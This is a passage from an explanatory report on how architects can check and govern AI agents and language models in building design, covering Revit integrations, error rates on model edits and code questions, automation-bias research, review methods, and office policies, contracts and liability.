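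Apart from Kimi K3 and the weakest model, the untrained language models correctly made 77 to 86% of edits to a single element's properties, but only 13 to 38% of edits where a wall moves and the adjoining rooms must follow. The larger trained model got all 100 of these wall edits right. Training therefore seems able to overcome this difficulty, at least for dependencies that someone has written down.

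None of these papers tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The models they tested were already behind the best available by late 2026, so the best current models may score considerably higher.

### What Revit lets an agent do

Autodesk, which makes Revit, expanded what agents can do in the program several times during 2026. In April, Autodesk (2026) announced a preview of an assistant inside Revit for a limited set of tasks. The assistant can answer questions about the building model, make schedules and drawing sheets, manage rooms and modify elements.

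*Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server* (Brumm, June 2026) describes how outside assistants such as Claude can connect to a Revit model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI to other software. The seven tools in this preview only read the building model, for example by searching it, selecting elements or exporting a view. Autodesk plans to put the tools for changing the model in a separate server, so that an office can allow one without the other. This is a good way to keep architects in control, because an agent without editing tools can't change the model by mistake.

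But a Revit help page with almost the same name, Autodesk's *Revit Public MCP Server (Tech Preview)*, mentions using the assistant to edit parameters in bulk. A parameter can be a door number or a fire rating, so an office should check which tools are switched on before assuming the connection is read-only.

By September, the assistant could also build and run scripts in Dynamo, Revit's visual scripting tool. According to *Dynamo 4.2 in Revit 2027.3* (Pierson, 2026), it can place and connect the parts of a script, set the inputs, run the script and report back, all from one prompt. Dynamo scripts can create and alter many elements at once, so a single sentence can now change much of a building model. On the same day, Autodesk (2026) previewed more agents for its cloud products, including Forma.

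There is less independent evidence about how reliable this is. In a hands-on test, AEC Magazine's *Giving AI actual write access in Revit* found that Revit 2027's own AI couldn't change geometry, while Claude could when connected through MCP and pyRevit, an add-in for running scripts. Claude made ceilings room by room, correctly and faster than a person would. It did less well on stairs, which depend on the height of the storey and a hole in the floor above, whereas a ceiling can follow the outline of its room.

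BIMsmith's company blog post *Revit 2027* describes a trial of Autodesk's assistant in five scenarios. Each command appears on screen as it runs, with a checkmark when it finishes, and the building model changes immediately. This lets the architect see what the assistant is doing. But a checkmark shows only that a command ran, and would presumably have appeared even when Claude Sonnet misplaced a window.

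Five scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate. The benchmark scores don't provide one for Autodesk's product either, because the agents tested edited IFC files with Python instead of using it. An office could estimate the rate for its own work by copying a finished project, asking the tool for 30 typical edits and counting the faults.

### Accepting one change at a time

Given these error rates, an architect should treat each edit as a proposal to accept or reject. The steps below are based on the research systems and their failures, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence in an office.

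| Step | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for one bounded edit | The agent choosing the wrong object or doing more than asked | A bad instruction |
| Compare the building model before and after | Changed values, such as a fire rating that has become blank | Things that should have changed but didn't |
| Run automatic rule checks | Broken links, faulty geometry and missing values | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
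| Look at the parts that should be untouched | Damage to neighbouring rooms and other floors | Faults with no visible sign |
| Keep a way to undo the edit | Permanent damage to the building model | Work built on the faulty version, and drawings already sent out |
| Have a named person accept it | An edit that passes the checks but makes no sense | Whatever that person doesn't know or notice |

A bounded edit specifies the object, the change and anything else that may change with it. Selecting an object on screen is safer than describing it. On the BIBIMBAP benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 62% when the task gave identifiers and measurements, but 21% when it described objects by their relations to others. If the architect does use a description, she can ask the agent to highlight the object so she can check it before the edit. Kujat and colleagues give the example instruction "Delete all doors on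 the first floor". The agent could delete the wrong doors, because "first floor" means street level to an American architect but one storey up to a British one.

*A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) presents software in which an agent writes a short program in a special language, and a compiler checks it and turns it into commands for Revit. If a name matches nothing in the building model, or matches several things, the compiler stops and lists the candidates instead of guessing. It also records every value it fills in when the agent leaves one out.

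Next, the architect needs to see what changed. When the agent standardised the library's forty doors, it removed the staircase door's 60-minute fire rating. A list of changed values would have shown this.

Pictures of the edit are a weaker check. Zhang and colleagues showed a practitioner before-and-after views of 30 edits with the changed elements highlighted, and the practitioner couldn't judge nine of them. The practitioner agreed with the automatic checks on 19 of the other 21. This supports the checks, but it is only one person's opinion of one system's edits.

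Even a full list of changes shows only what the software compares. Zhang and colleagues' system doesn't compare stored quantities, and its editing functions don't recalculate them. If an agent widens the staircase door from 1 metre to 1.2, the volume of the wall falls from 3.18 to about 3.10 cubic metres, but the file may still give 3.18 and the cost estimate may still use that figure. The list also won't include a room that the agent failed to adjust after moving a wall, because the room didn't change.

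Rule checks can find that kind of omission. Zhang and colleagues use four, which test whether:

- the file has no new technical errors and the edited objects still have workable geometry;
- the requested change happened;
- everything that had to follow did so;
- nothing else changed.

These checks need a specification of what the edit should do. In the research, a program wrote both the instruction and the specification. In an office, someone would have to turn "move this window to the right" into a specification. If the agent that makes the edit also writes the specification and misunderstands "right", the edit can pass all four checks with the window in the wrong place. The architect, or at least a separate program, should therefore set the expected result.

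The checks also rely on links that the file may not contain. Six of the 13 real projects recorded neither the connections between walls nor the boundaries between walls and rooms. In those files, the software can't require a room to follow its wall, because the file doesn't link the two. An office whose models lack these links gets weaker checks, and the software doesn't display a warning. The checks don't test whether the building meets the building code.

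Parts of the building model that the agent wasn't asked to change need a separate check because elements can share data. Two walls may use the same stored profile, so editing one can reshape the other elsewhere in the building. In Zhang and colleagues' test, about 2.5% of the larger trained model's results failed the check for unwanted changes, or around 50 of 1,990 tasks. After an edit to the reading room, the architect can open the rooms on either side and the floors above and below. This takes a minute or two and may also reveal something the rules didn't cover, such as a window that now looks onto a duct.

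Undoing an edit is easy if the software saves a numbered copy after each one, as Zhang and colleagues' system does. It is harder when nobody knows whether the edit went through. Suppose the connection drops just after the agent tells Revit to add a door. If the agent assumes the command failed and tries again, the wall may get two doors in the same place. Kuklev's software marks such an edit as unconfirmed and requires a check before another attempt. Undoing an edit also becomes less practical once other work depends on it. If the agent moves a window and the structural engineer then sizes a beam around it, restoring the old file discards the engineer's work too.

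Kuklev distinguishes between three things that many tools combine into a single report of success: a valid program, a completed edit, and a building that meets its requirements. An agent can move the library's window correctly and leave the librarian at the desk unable to see the children's corner. The software can't decide whether the building still meets its requirements, so the person who accepts the edit has to, and they need to know why the window was there.

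Kuklev also argues that whoever signs needs a record of who decided each element, on what basis, what has been checked and what remains unknown. For the window, this could be one line listing the instruction, the changes, the check results and the architect's name. The record would also help her show a licensing board which decisions she made. Kuklev hasn't yet tested whether agents make fewer mistakes with this software than when they write Revit code directly. In the product that includes it, 74% of the 407 commands logged in May and June 2026 were still free-form code, which can do almost anything to a building model and is hard for an architect to review.

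Going through all the steps for each of 200 edits would use up much of the time the agent saved, and people get worse at checking as the list grows. The architect can approve similar edits together if she limits what may change. She could let the agent renumber all forty doors at once, provided the software rejects the whole batch if anything except the door numbers changes. Moving the staircase wall deserves its own review, because the rooms, doors and fire protection all depend on where it goes.

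## Checking AI answers on building codes and technical design

An architect who checks every edit to the library's building model can still get the design wrong if she has misunderstood the building code. Suppose the library is in Hong Kong, and she wants the door of its 60-person reading room to open inwards so that it doesn't hit people walking past. She asks a language model whether this is allowed. The model answers yes and gives a limit of 75 people for inward-opening doors, along with a clause number.

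That answer is invented for this example, and the real rule is stricter. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar question about a restaurant. The correct answer is that a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape, because a crowd pressing against an inward-opening door can trap everyone behind it.

How easily the architect finds the mistake depends on where the clause number came from. If the model made it up, she will know as soon as she looks for it in the code. A superseded clause is harder to catch, because she will still find it in an old copy of the code on the office server. Hong Kong's code still has "2011" in its title, but Qiu and colleagues worked from the 2024 version, so she can't tell from the title whether her copy is current. A current clause about some other kind of door may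 be the hardest to catch, because she will find a paragraph about doors when she looks up the number and may stop checking there.

An architect can't tell from the wording of an AI answer whether it is fabricated. Language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025). The paper gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that didn't exist.

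### How often the answers are right

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on Hong Kong's fire code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those that two experts accepted as valid. The researchers tested 12 language models, then had architects and fire engineers grade the open answers from four of them, one of which was run in two modes.

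| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named in the prompt | Multiple choice, Hong Kong not named | Open answers: accuracy | Open answers: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 66% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 89% | 86% | 64% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 79% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 73% | 57% | 67% |

The open questions are closer to office work than multiple-choice ones, because architects aren't given a list of options that includes the right answer. The accuracy scores for these questions are average grades, not the share of correct answers, and most of the answers had a major problem. An answer gets 80% if it cites a real but irrelevant clause, 60% if it leaves out critical information, 30% if it includes fabricated content, and nothing if it fundamentally misunderstands the rule. The 80% grade seems generous,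 because someone who quickly looks up the clause will find that it exists and could easily miss that it's irrelevant.

All five sets of answers scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy. Naming Hong Kong in the prompt raised the multiple-choice scores by two to five points. Architects should therefore always name the jurisdiction, and it seems sensible to name the version of the code as well.

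These language models are older than the best available in late 2026, which would probably score higher. But better models won't settle every question. The researchers excluded 32 of the 100 open questions from the graded results because the experts disagreed too much, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. When a rule is open to interpretation, the architect needs to ask the authority, but may not realize this if a language model gives a single confident answer.

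Checking a whole building model involves longer chains of reasoning. To find out how wide an exit must be, software has to identify what the room is for, look up how much floor area the code allows per person for that use, divide the room's area by that figure, and then look up the width for that number of people. With made-up factors, a reading room of 120 square metres at 2 square metres per person holds 60 people. If the software misclassifies it as an office at 9 square metres per person, it calculates 13 people and doesn't apply the rule for doors serving more than 30. The answer would be wrong even if every clause it cited were genuine and current.

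*Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to follow such chains. It links the user's question to the relevant clauses, tables and parts of the building model, and shows the path it took. It answered 84.3% of 679 expert-verified fire-safety queries correctly, a good result for a hard task, though about one answer in six was wrong.

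Language models can instead write a checking program once, which people can then read, test and reuse. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with ten real building rules. For each rule, experts wrote a plain-language interpretation and labelled the relevant parts of two building models with the correct results. The language models could practise on one building model, and the researchers used the other for testing.

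The programs that the four language models wrote from the written rule alone scored 47% on average. The average rose to 85% when a fixed loop of planning, writing and testing compared each program's results with the experts' labels on the practice model. The score also penalizes programs for failing to find elements they should have checked. Results varied widely between language models. DeepSeek-v4-flash reached 95%, while the weakest was barely half as accurate as GPT-5.5. The researchers scored the best version from each run, which may inflate the results, since an office wouldn't know which version was best.

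Their programs can return "manual check" when geometry isn't enough to decide whether a design complies, as with an oddly shaped staircase. Any checking tool should have this option, because a tool that can only pass or fail a staircase will sometimes pass one that an architect should look at.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Since none of these tools is reliable enough to use unchecked, vendors and professional bodies usually recommend that a person review the output. This review gives less protection when the reviewer is prone to automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of this bias and describes two kinds of error.

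A commission error means acting on wrong advice, such as drawing the reading-room door to open inwards. An omission error means failing to act because the software gave no warning. Suppose an automatic checker lists 12 problems in the library and the architect fixes all 12. A thirteenth stays in the drawings because nobody wrote a rule for it, and reviewing the checker's output can't reveal it.

Accurate software can make both errors more likely. Romeo and Conti note that people often stop evaluating a system critically once they see it as highly reliable. An architect who has looked up thirty clauses and found them all correct has a fairly good reason to skip checking the next one, even though it may be wrong.

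The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Online workers in the US looked at tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. They had to say whether the figure was correct under rules printed on the screen. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

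Participants caught a mistyped number 82% of the time and a figure from the wrong year or emissions category about 77% of the time, but they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. There were four wrong figures and four kinds of error, so the 31% probably comes from a single table and could easily have been different with another. The pattern is still worrying for code checks, because anyone can see that a door width of 58 mm instead of 850 mm is wrong, but only a reviewer who knows the rule will notice a door that opens inward when it shouldn't.

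Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes automation bias caused, since some people would have misread the rules without them. This matters less for the library than for psychology, because the fault is in the drawings either way. The experiment may make review look better than it would be in an office. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one error in twenty suggestions has less reason to stay alert.

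A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People sceptical of it missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### When the reviewers are experts

Online workers know little about emissions accounting and have no reputation at stake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a task from their own field. The experts assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with predictions from a working AI system. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test.

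The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong prediction. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, because people's estimates differ from one attempt to the next and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure that difference. The rate would also depend on how often the software is wrong, and this system made substantial errors on about half of the images.

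The experts did half of the assessments under time pressure. In those, they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them their estimates were further from the truth, although they weren't misled more often. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. The lesson for architects is to avoid leaving the review until just before the drawings go out.

Participants in two design experiments made a different mistake by rejecting good advice. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people, mostly engineering students, to choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets. A simulated AI suggested one bracket from each pair. When one bracket was better, the AI suggested it 71% of the time, so anyone who always chose the better bracket would have agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Participants typically agreed with it only 57% of the time in the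 first experiment and 62% in the second. They chose the better bracket about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the AI did, but they would have done better still by accepting more of its good advice.

When neither bracket was better overall, the AI's suggestion was random. Participants still followed it 78% of the time when they had two criteria to balance, weight and strength. When manufacturing time was added as a third criterion, they followed it about 45% of the time, which is close to chance. It isn't clear why the extra criterion had this effect.

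This result matters because technical design involves many such choices. Two positions for the library's staircase may both satisfy the code, one giving a shorter escape route and the other more daylight. A reviewer who checks only for mistakes will accept whichever position the software suggests, so a random choice becomes part of the building. An early image can settle a design in a similar way through design fixation, the tendency to stay close to ideas already seen.

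The best reason for optimism comes from Ziadeh and Knoche's (2025) *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though their list of nine includes one study twice. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The few studies that tested experts on realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these include all four that found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people without a stake in the answer don't try very hard.

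This is plausible, and the pathology result fits it, since the experts were misled fairly rarely. But there are few studies, and the experts differed from the online workers in knowledge, motivation and task, so it's hard to say which of these helped. An architect is also expert in only part of what she checks. She may spot a bad staircase at once, but when she reviews a smoke-control calculation, she is more like the online workers with their emissions tables.

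None of these experiments tested practising architects as users of AI. The architects in Hong Kong had a reference answer when they graded AI answers, so their grades are weak evidence of how many errors they would catch at work without one. Some of them also marked more harshly once they knew that AI had written the text. Architects may therefore be more suspicious than the online workers, but any figure for how often they miss errors is a guess.

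### Ways to improve the review

Commit-first review has the most support of the remedies considered here. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Forming a view first and then using AI to test it can lead to more accurate decisions. The architect would write "opens outwards, because more than 30 people" before opening the AI's answer about the reading room door. If the tool then returns "inwards", she will see the disagreement and have to resolve it.

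The pathologists had also given their own estimates first, but at least two weeks earlier, so they had probably forgotten them. This suggests keeping the first answer in view. Commit-first review can also help an architect catch problems that an automatic checker misses, if she lists the problems she expects before running it. If she expected a warning about the staircase door and gets none, she has a reason to check the door herself. Commit-first review is slower, though, because answering a question properly takes much longer than reading someone else's answer.

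Links to sources are much quicker to use. With a link to the authority's current text, an architect can spot an invented clause at once and a superseded one almost as quickly, but a link to the software company's own summary may not reveal either problem. No link will show that the software has classified the reading room as an office. Romeo and Conti report that people trust automation too readily when its output is hard to verify, and that putting more effort into verification makes them less complacent. Links make checking easier, but people still have to open them, so an office could ask staff to record the clause's exact wording and version beside each answer, which requires opening the code.

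Explanations of AI suggestions have been less helpful than they sound. In the bracket experiments, half of the people in the three-criteria version also saw an example of a similar design that the AI would have suggested, but this made no detectable difference to their choices. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A language model can argue convincingly for an inward-opening door whether or not the code allows one. Asking for the inputs, such as the room's area, its classification and the number of people, would be more useful because the architect can check each one against the drawings.

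Another idea is to plant some wrong answers in the list and see whether the reviewer finds them. None of these studies tested this in an office, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that made one, three or five mistakes in ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a 50-cent reward. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. Seeing more errors made people less willing to rely on the AI, but the experiment didn't test whether they got better at finding errors.

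Beck and colleagues came closer to testing that. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to how well people checked the rest. The two results may differ because Anthis and colleagues told participants how many mistakes the AI had made, while people checking the emissions tables had to notice the errors themselves. If so, an office that plants errors should show reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

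Planted errors are probably more useful for measuring the review than for improving it. If a reviewer finds five out of ten, the office can estimate the catch rate only roughly, because with so few errors the true rate could be between about 25% and 75%. The planted errors should go into a copy so that none ends up in the building.

A second reviewer can help. Two people who each catch half of the errors will together catch three-quarters, if they catch them independently. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because a second reviewer adds nothing when neither person knows the rule, as could happen with the answer about the reading-room door. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make the work look better than it is. The second person should therefore answer the question before seeing the tool's answer or the first reviewer's,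 at least on important items. Sceptics did better in the emissions experiment, which is also a reason to choose someone who doesn't much like the software.

The form that reviewers fill in can also affect how many errors they catch. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They objected less often and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. When a missed error would do much more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to let reviewers mark an answer "doubtful" with one click and have someone else find the right one.

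### Where to spend the checking time

An office can't work out every answer again itself, so it has to choose which ones to check most carefully. In this invented example, a tool has produced 200 answers about the library's technical design, and 10 are wrong. Forty of the answers are critical to safety, such as those on fire ratings and escape widths. The errors are evenly spread, so two of them are among those 40.

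Reading an AI answer takes 2 minutes and catches half of the errors, while working out the answer independently and then comparing the two takes 15 minutes and catches 90%.

| Method | Time | Errors left, on average | Safety-critical errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200 | 400 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| Work out the 40 critical items, read the other 160 | 920 minutes | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Work out all 200 | 3,000 minutes | 1 | 0.2 |

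If the architect reads everything, there is a 75% chance that at least one safety-critical error gets through. Working out the 40 critical items cuts this to 19% and takes less than nine extra hours. Working out the other 160 would take nearly 35 more hours and wouldn't further reduce the risk from critical errors.

The middle option, working out only the critical items, takes 520 extra minutes and removes only 0.8 of an error, or 650 minutes per error. Working out the remaining items removes another 3.2 errors in 2,080 minutes, which is also 650 minutes per error. The rates match because the example spreads the errors evenly. The only reason to start with the critical items is therefore that their errors are much more serious, since a missing fire rating can kill someone, while the wrong finish on a door handle can be fixed with a phone call.

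Reading may catch fewer than the assumed half of the errors. If it catches only 31%, the rate for rule-based errors in the emissions experiment, reading all 200 answers leaves 6.9 errors, about 1.4 of them critical. Removing each remaining error by working out answers independently then takes about 440 minutes instead of 650. More answers are therefore worth working out independently when people catch fewer errors by reading. An office could plant errors in some answers to help find out which rate is closer to its own.

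Adding a second reader is a strong alternative to independent work. If two people each read all 200 answers and independently catch half of the errors, they take 800 minutes in total and leave 2.5 errors, compared with 4.2 for the mixed method. But they leave more critical errors, an average of 0.5 compared with 0.2. The second reader's advantage would also shrink if both people tended to miss the same errors. An office might reasonably use a second reader for routine items and independent work for critical ones.

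The method also depends on sorting the list correctly. If the architect mistakes 10 of the 40 critical items for routine ones and only reads them, the average number of critical errors left doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. She should decide which questions are critical before she sees the answers, since a confidently worded answer can make a critical question look routine. If she's unsure about an item, it's usually worth taking the extra 13 minutes to check it as critical.

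Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose the software has classified the reading room as an office, and 12 of the 200 answers depend on the number of people in it. An architect reviewing those answers one by one would have to find the same mistake 12 times, and each answer might look correct for a room that holds 13 people. The architect could prevent all 12 errors by spending 15 minutes at the start working out the classification and the number of people. The architect should therefore begin with the facts that many answers depend on, even if they look too simple to check.

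## Office rules, client agreements and insurance

Without a written rule, architects in the same office may differ on whether they work out every fire rating themselves. Most offices have no such rule. Croft and Benz report that in RIBA's 2026 survey, 19% of practices had a written AI policy, 17% were drafting one and 15% planned to. Since 74% of practices use AI on at least the occasional project, at least 55% use it without a written policy. Among large practices, 56% have a policy and over 90% use AI, so at least a third use it without one.

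In total, 51% of practices have an AI policy, are drafting one or plan to write one. A year earlier, a similar share of respondents (53%) expected their practice to have one within two years, according to RIBA's *Artificial intelligence white paper*. A sole practitioner may manage well without a policy because she knows her own habits, but her client and insurer can't check habits that aren't written down.

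### The AIA's guidance for firms

The AIA's three-page *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025, last updated in October) gives American architects a starting point, but its main items leave much for each office to decide.

| Subject | What the AIA asks for | What the office still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Qualified professionals review and validate all AI output | Who is qualified, and how much checking is enough |
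| Oversight | "Clear responsibility" for tools and outputs | Whether one named person holds it, and whether that person can stop a drawing going out |
| Tools | A policy on approved systems and uses | What a tool must do to be approved, and whether a new version needs approval again |
| Confidentiality | No confidential client or firm data in unvetted systems | What vetting involves, and which project data is confidential |
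| Disclosure | Tell clients and stakeholders when and how AI is in use | Which uses are too small to mention |
| Subconsultants | Set expectations, including disclosure of AI-assisted work, and consider contract clauses | What to do if the engineer ignores them |

The most important gap concerns review. A rule to review "all" AI output literally covers 200 concept images and every renumbered door, so an office that adopts it unchanged will probably break it within a week. The office could instead require an architect to work out every fire rating and escape width before seeing the tool's answer, and a second person to read everything else. Someone from outside the office could check whether that happened, which they couldn't do with a promise to review AI output "appropriately".

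The AIA also urges firms to charge for outcomes instead of hours, so that clients don't take all the savings from AI as lower fees. The AIA represents architects and so has an interest in their income, but fees also affect control. If the council pays a fee based on the assumption that software has made technical design almost free, that fee won't cover the extra day or so of independent checking that the library's fire and escape requirements call for.

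### What surveyors must do

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone much further. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound its members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It doesn't bind architects as such, though some of them work for firms that RICS regulates.

RICS uses "must" for binding duties and "should" for recommended practice, which a member may replace with an equally good alternative. Nearly everything in the working sections of this standard is a "must". The few optional parts are minor, such as adding an analysis of strengths and weaknesses to the risk register.

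The duties apply when AI output has a "material impact" on the service, which includes a summary of documents that the surveyor then relies on in a report. For such uses, a firm must:

- record why AI is the most appropriate tool for the task;
- keep a register of the systems, their purposes, when the firm first used them and when it will next review them;
- train the people involved at least once a year;
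- review a register of AI risks at least every three months.

Architects could most usefully borrow surveyors' written reliability decision, which has no equivalent in the AIA guidance. It records the assumptions behind an output, any concerns about it, the reasons for those concerns and whether anything could reduce them. It also states whether the firm can reasonably use the output for its intended purpose. A named, suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output.

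When software produces outputs in bulk, firms must examine random samples at regular intervals, but RICS doesn't generally expect a decision about each output. The standard doesn't set the interval or the sample size. If the library's architect samples 20 of the 200 technical answers from the earlier example, in which 10 were wrong, she has a 34% chance of finding none of the wrong ones and a 90% chance of missing any particular mistake, such as the fire rating of the staircase door. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often a tool fails, but safety-critical answers need individual checks.

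Many in the industry weren't following the standard when it took effect. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) surveyed more than 3,100 surveyors and other professionals in the first quarter of 2026. In construction, 43% said their organisations were not aligned with the standard, as did 32% in commercial property. More of these respondents were unaware of the standard than knew about it but hadn't yet complied. Only 14% in construction and 22% in commercial property reported strong or full alignment. Some respondents weren't bound by the standard, and it was new, so next year's figures will be a better test.

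### While architects wait for RIBA

In the July 2026 statement that CIC reproduced, RIBA said it would develop an AI Overlay to its Plan of Work and a policy for responsible AI use during the year. An overlay adds guidance on one subject to each stage of the plan. RIBA does not appear to have published either document by early December, but it described the policy as "outlining best practice", which sounds more like the AIA's advice than the surveyors' duties.

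An office could adapt the stage-by-stage controls in *Human-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption in Architectural Practice* (Albano, 2026), which are based on a review of research and governance documents. Controls at concept design include a feasibility check and a record of AI use. Those at technical design include source verification and senior sign-off. Albano also sorts tasks into four levels of risk. Brainstorming is low risk and needs only the user's judgement and an informal check by a colleague. Draft specifications are high risk and need senior review and a log of decisions. Regulatory submissions are critical and need a specialist's review and formal sign-off.

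These levels depend on how people use the output, which can change even if nobody edits it. An image of the library made for an internal brainstorm is low risk until someone emails it to the council, which may then expect the building to look like that. An office should therefore reconsider the level whenever someone shares work beyond its original audience. The framework is drawn from the literature and has not been tried in offices, so how many errors it would prevent is not yet known.

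### A record for one staircase

Albano lists six things to record: the tool, the input, the output, the edits, the checks and the final decision. The invented record below adds the architect's own first answer and the assumptions and concerns that RICS requires. In this example, the library's services engineer needs more room for ducts, so the storey height has risen from 3.6 to 4.2 metres, and the architect has asked an AI agent to revise the staircase.

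| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Main staircase, ground to first floor |
| Tool and version | Modelling agent 3.2, able to read the building model but not edit it |
| Input | "Revise the main stair for a storey height of 4.2 m", with model file 41 |
| Own answer, written first | 28 risers of 150 mm, so the stair gets longer |
| Output, saved unedited | 24 risers of 175 mm and 23 treads of 280 mm; length stays at 6.44 m |
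| Checks | Redid the sums. Looked up step sizes in the current code and pasted in the wording and edition. Drew the section to check headroom. |
| Assumptions and concerns | The agent kept the length fixed, though nobody asked it to. The engineer has yet to confirm 4.2 m. |
| Changes | 28 risers of 150 mm and 27 treads of 280 mm; length now 7.56 m. Took the extra 1.12 m from the store room. |
| Reason | Small children and older visitors will use these stairs all day |
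| Accepted by | J. Reid, project architect, 14 October 2026 |

The agent correctly calculated that 24 risers of 175 mm make 4.2 metres. A record containing only "checked, no errors" would have left out the choice between keeping the gentle steps and keeping the store room. If the engineer later finds a way to fit the ducts into less space, anyone who reads this record will know that the metre can be returned to the store room.

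The office should save the output itself because the same prompt may produce a different staircase next month, and the software company may have replaced that version of the tool by then.

A record like this might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for a staircase but far too long for a door number, so forty renumbered doors can share one line. The form is also easy to fake, because someone can write their "own answer" after reading the agent's, and an agent could fill in every row. If the architect saves their answer as a separate file before opening the tool's output, it at least has an earlier time stamp.

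### Telling the client, and asking the consultants

RICS members must tell clients in writing, before using AI in a material way, when they will use it and for what purpose. Their terms must also explain how a client can challenge its use, seek redress or, if possible, opt out. An architect could similarly state in the library's appointment that the office makes concept images with a generator and drafts specification clauses with a language model, but that an architect works out the fire and escape requirements independently. This would give the council specific uses to question, which a clause stating only that the office "may use AI" would not.

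Some clients don't want architects to use AI at all. RIBA's *What are the risks to architects and practices who use AI?* (2025), an interview with the construction lawyer May Winfield, warns that tender documents may forbid using AI to prepare the bid, or set other conditions. An office can break such a ban by accident, because software companies have added AI features to subscriptions it already pays for. Before signing, the office should ask whether the ban covers those features.

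Winfield also compares entering a practice's data into a public AI tool to putting it in "a publicly accessible box or forum". Under RICS's *Client information note*, surveyors must get a client's express written consent before uploading that client's confidential data, and must take reasonable steps to check the risk. At the library, such data might include a plan showing the alarms and the staff entrance.

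The architect also depends on AI that other people use. Croft and Benz advise making sure that neither the architect's use of AI nor a subconsultant's conflicts with the appointment, and considering AI terms in both the appointment and the subconsultant's agreement. *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026) reports guidance from the UK body for building services engineers. A position statement doesn't entitle the architect to see how a duct or beam was sized, but a contract can, by requiring the engineer to identify AI-assisted calculations, name the person who checked them and keep the inputs.

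The client may also supply AI output. If the council brings an AI-generated picture or plan, the agreement can treat it as a statement of preferences that the architect may depart from. The AIA tells firms to prepare for AI systems that clients run, and to keep "appropriate professional authority" when working with them. Suppose the council's chatbot returns forty comments on every set of drawings. Unless the agreement names someone at the council to decide which comments are instructions, the architect may end up redesigning the library in response to comments that no one at the council has approved.

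### Who pays for the software's mistake, and who owns the facade

Software contracts commonly cap the maker's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the office pays £2,000 a year for a tool and a wrong staircase width costs £60,000 to put right, such a cap leaves at least £58,000 for the office or its insurer, even if the software was at fault. RICS firms must ask suppliers in writing about the type and extent of their liability, and record the risk if they get little or no answer. An office that learns of a low cap may decide not to use the tool for staircases.

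Some large technology companies offer to cover customers against copyright claims, on terms that vary. This could help if a generated facade turns out to resemble somebody else's building. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports experts' warnings that generated plans could infringe copyright if they mimic existing designs. In RIBA's 2026 survey, 76% of respondents agreed that AI increases the risk of imitation, up from 69% the year before. Even with cover, a successful claim could force an architect to abandon the original facade and redesign it late in the project.

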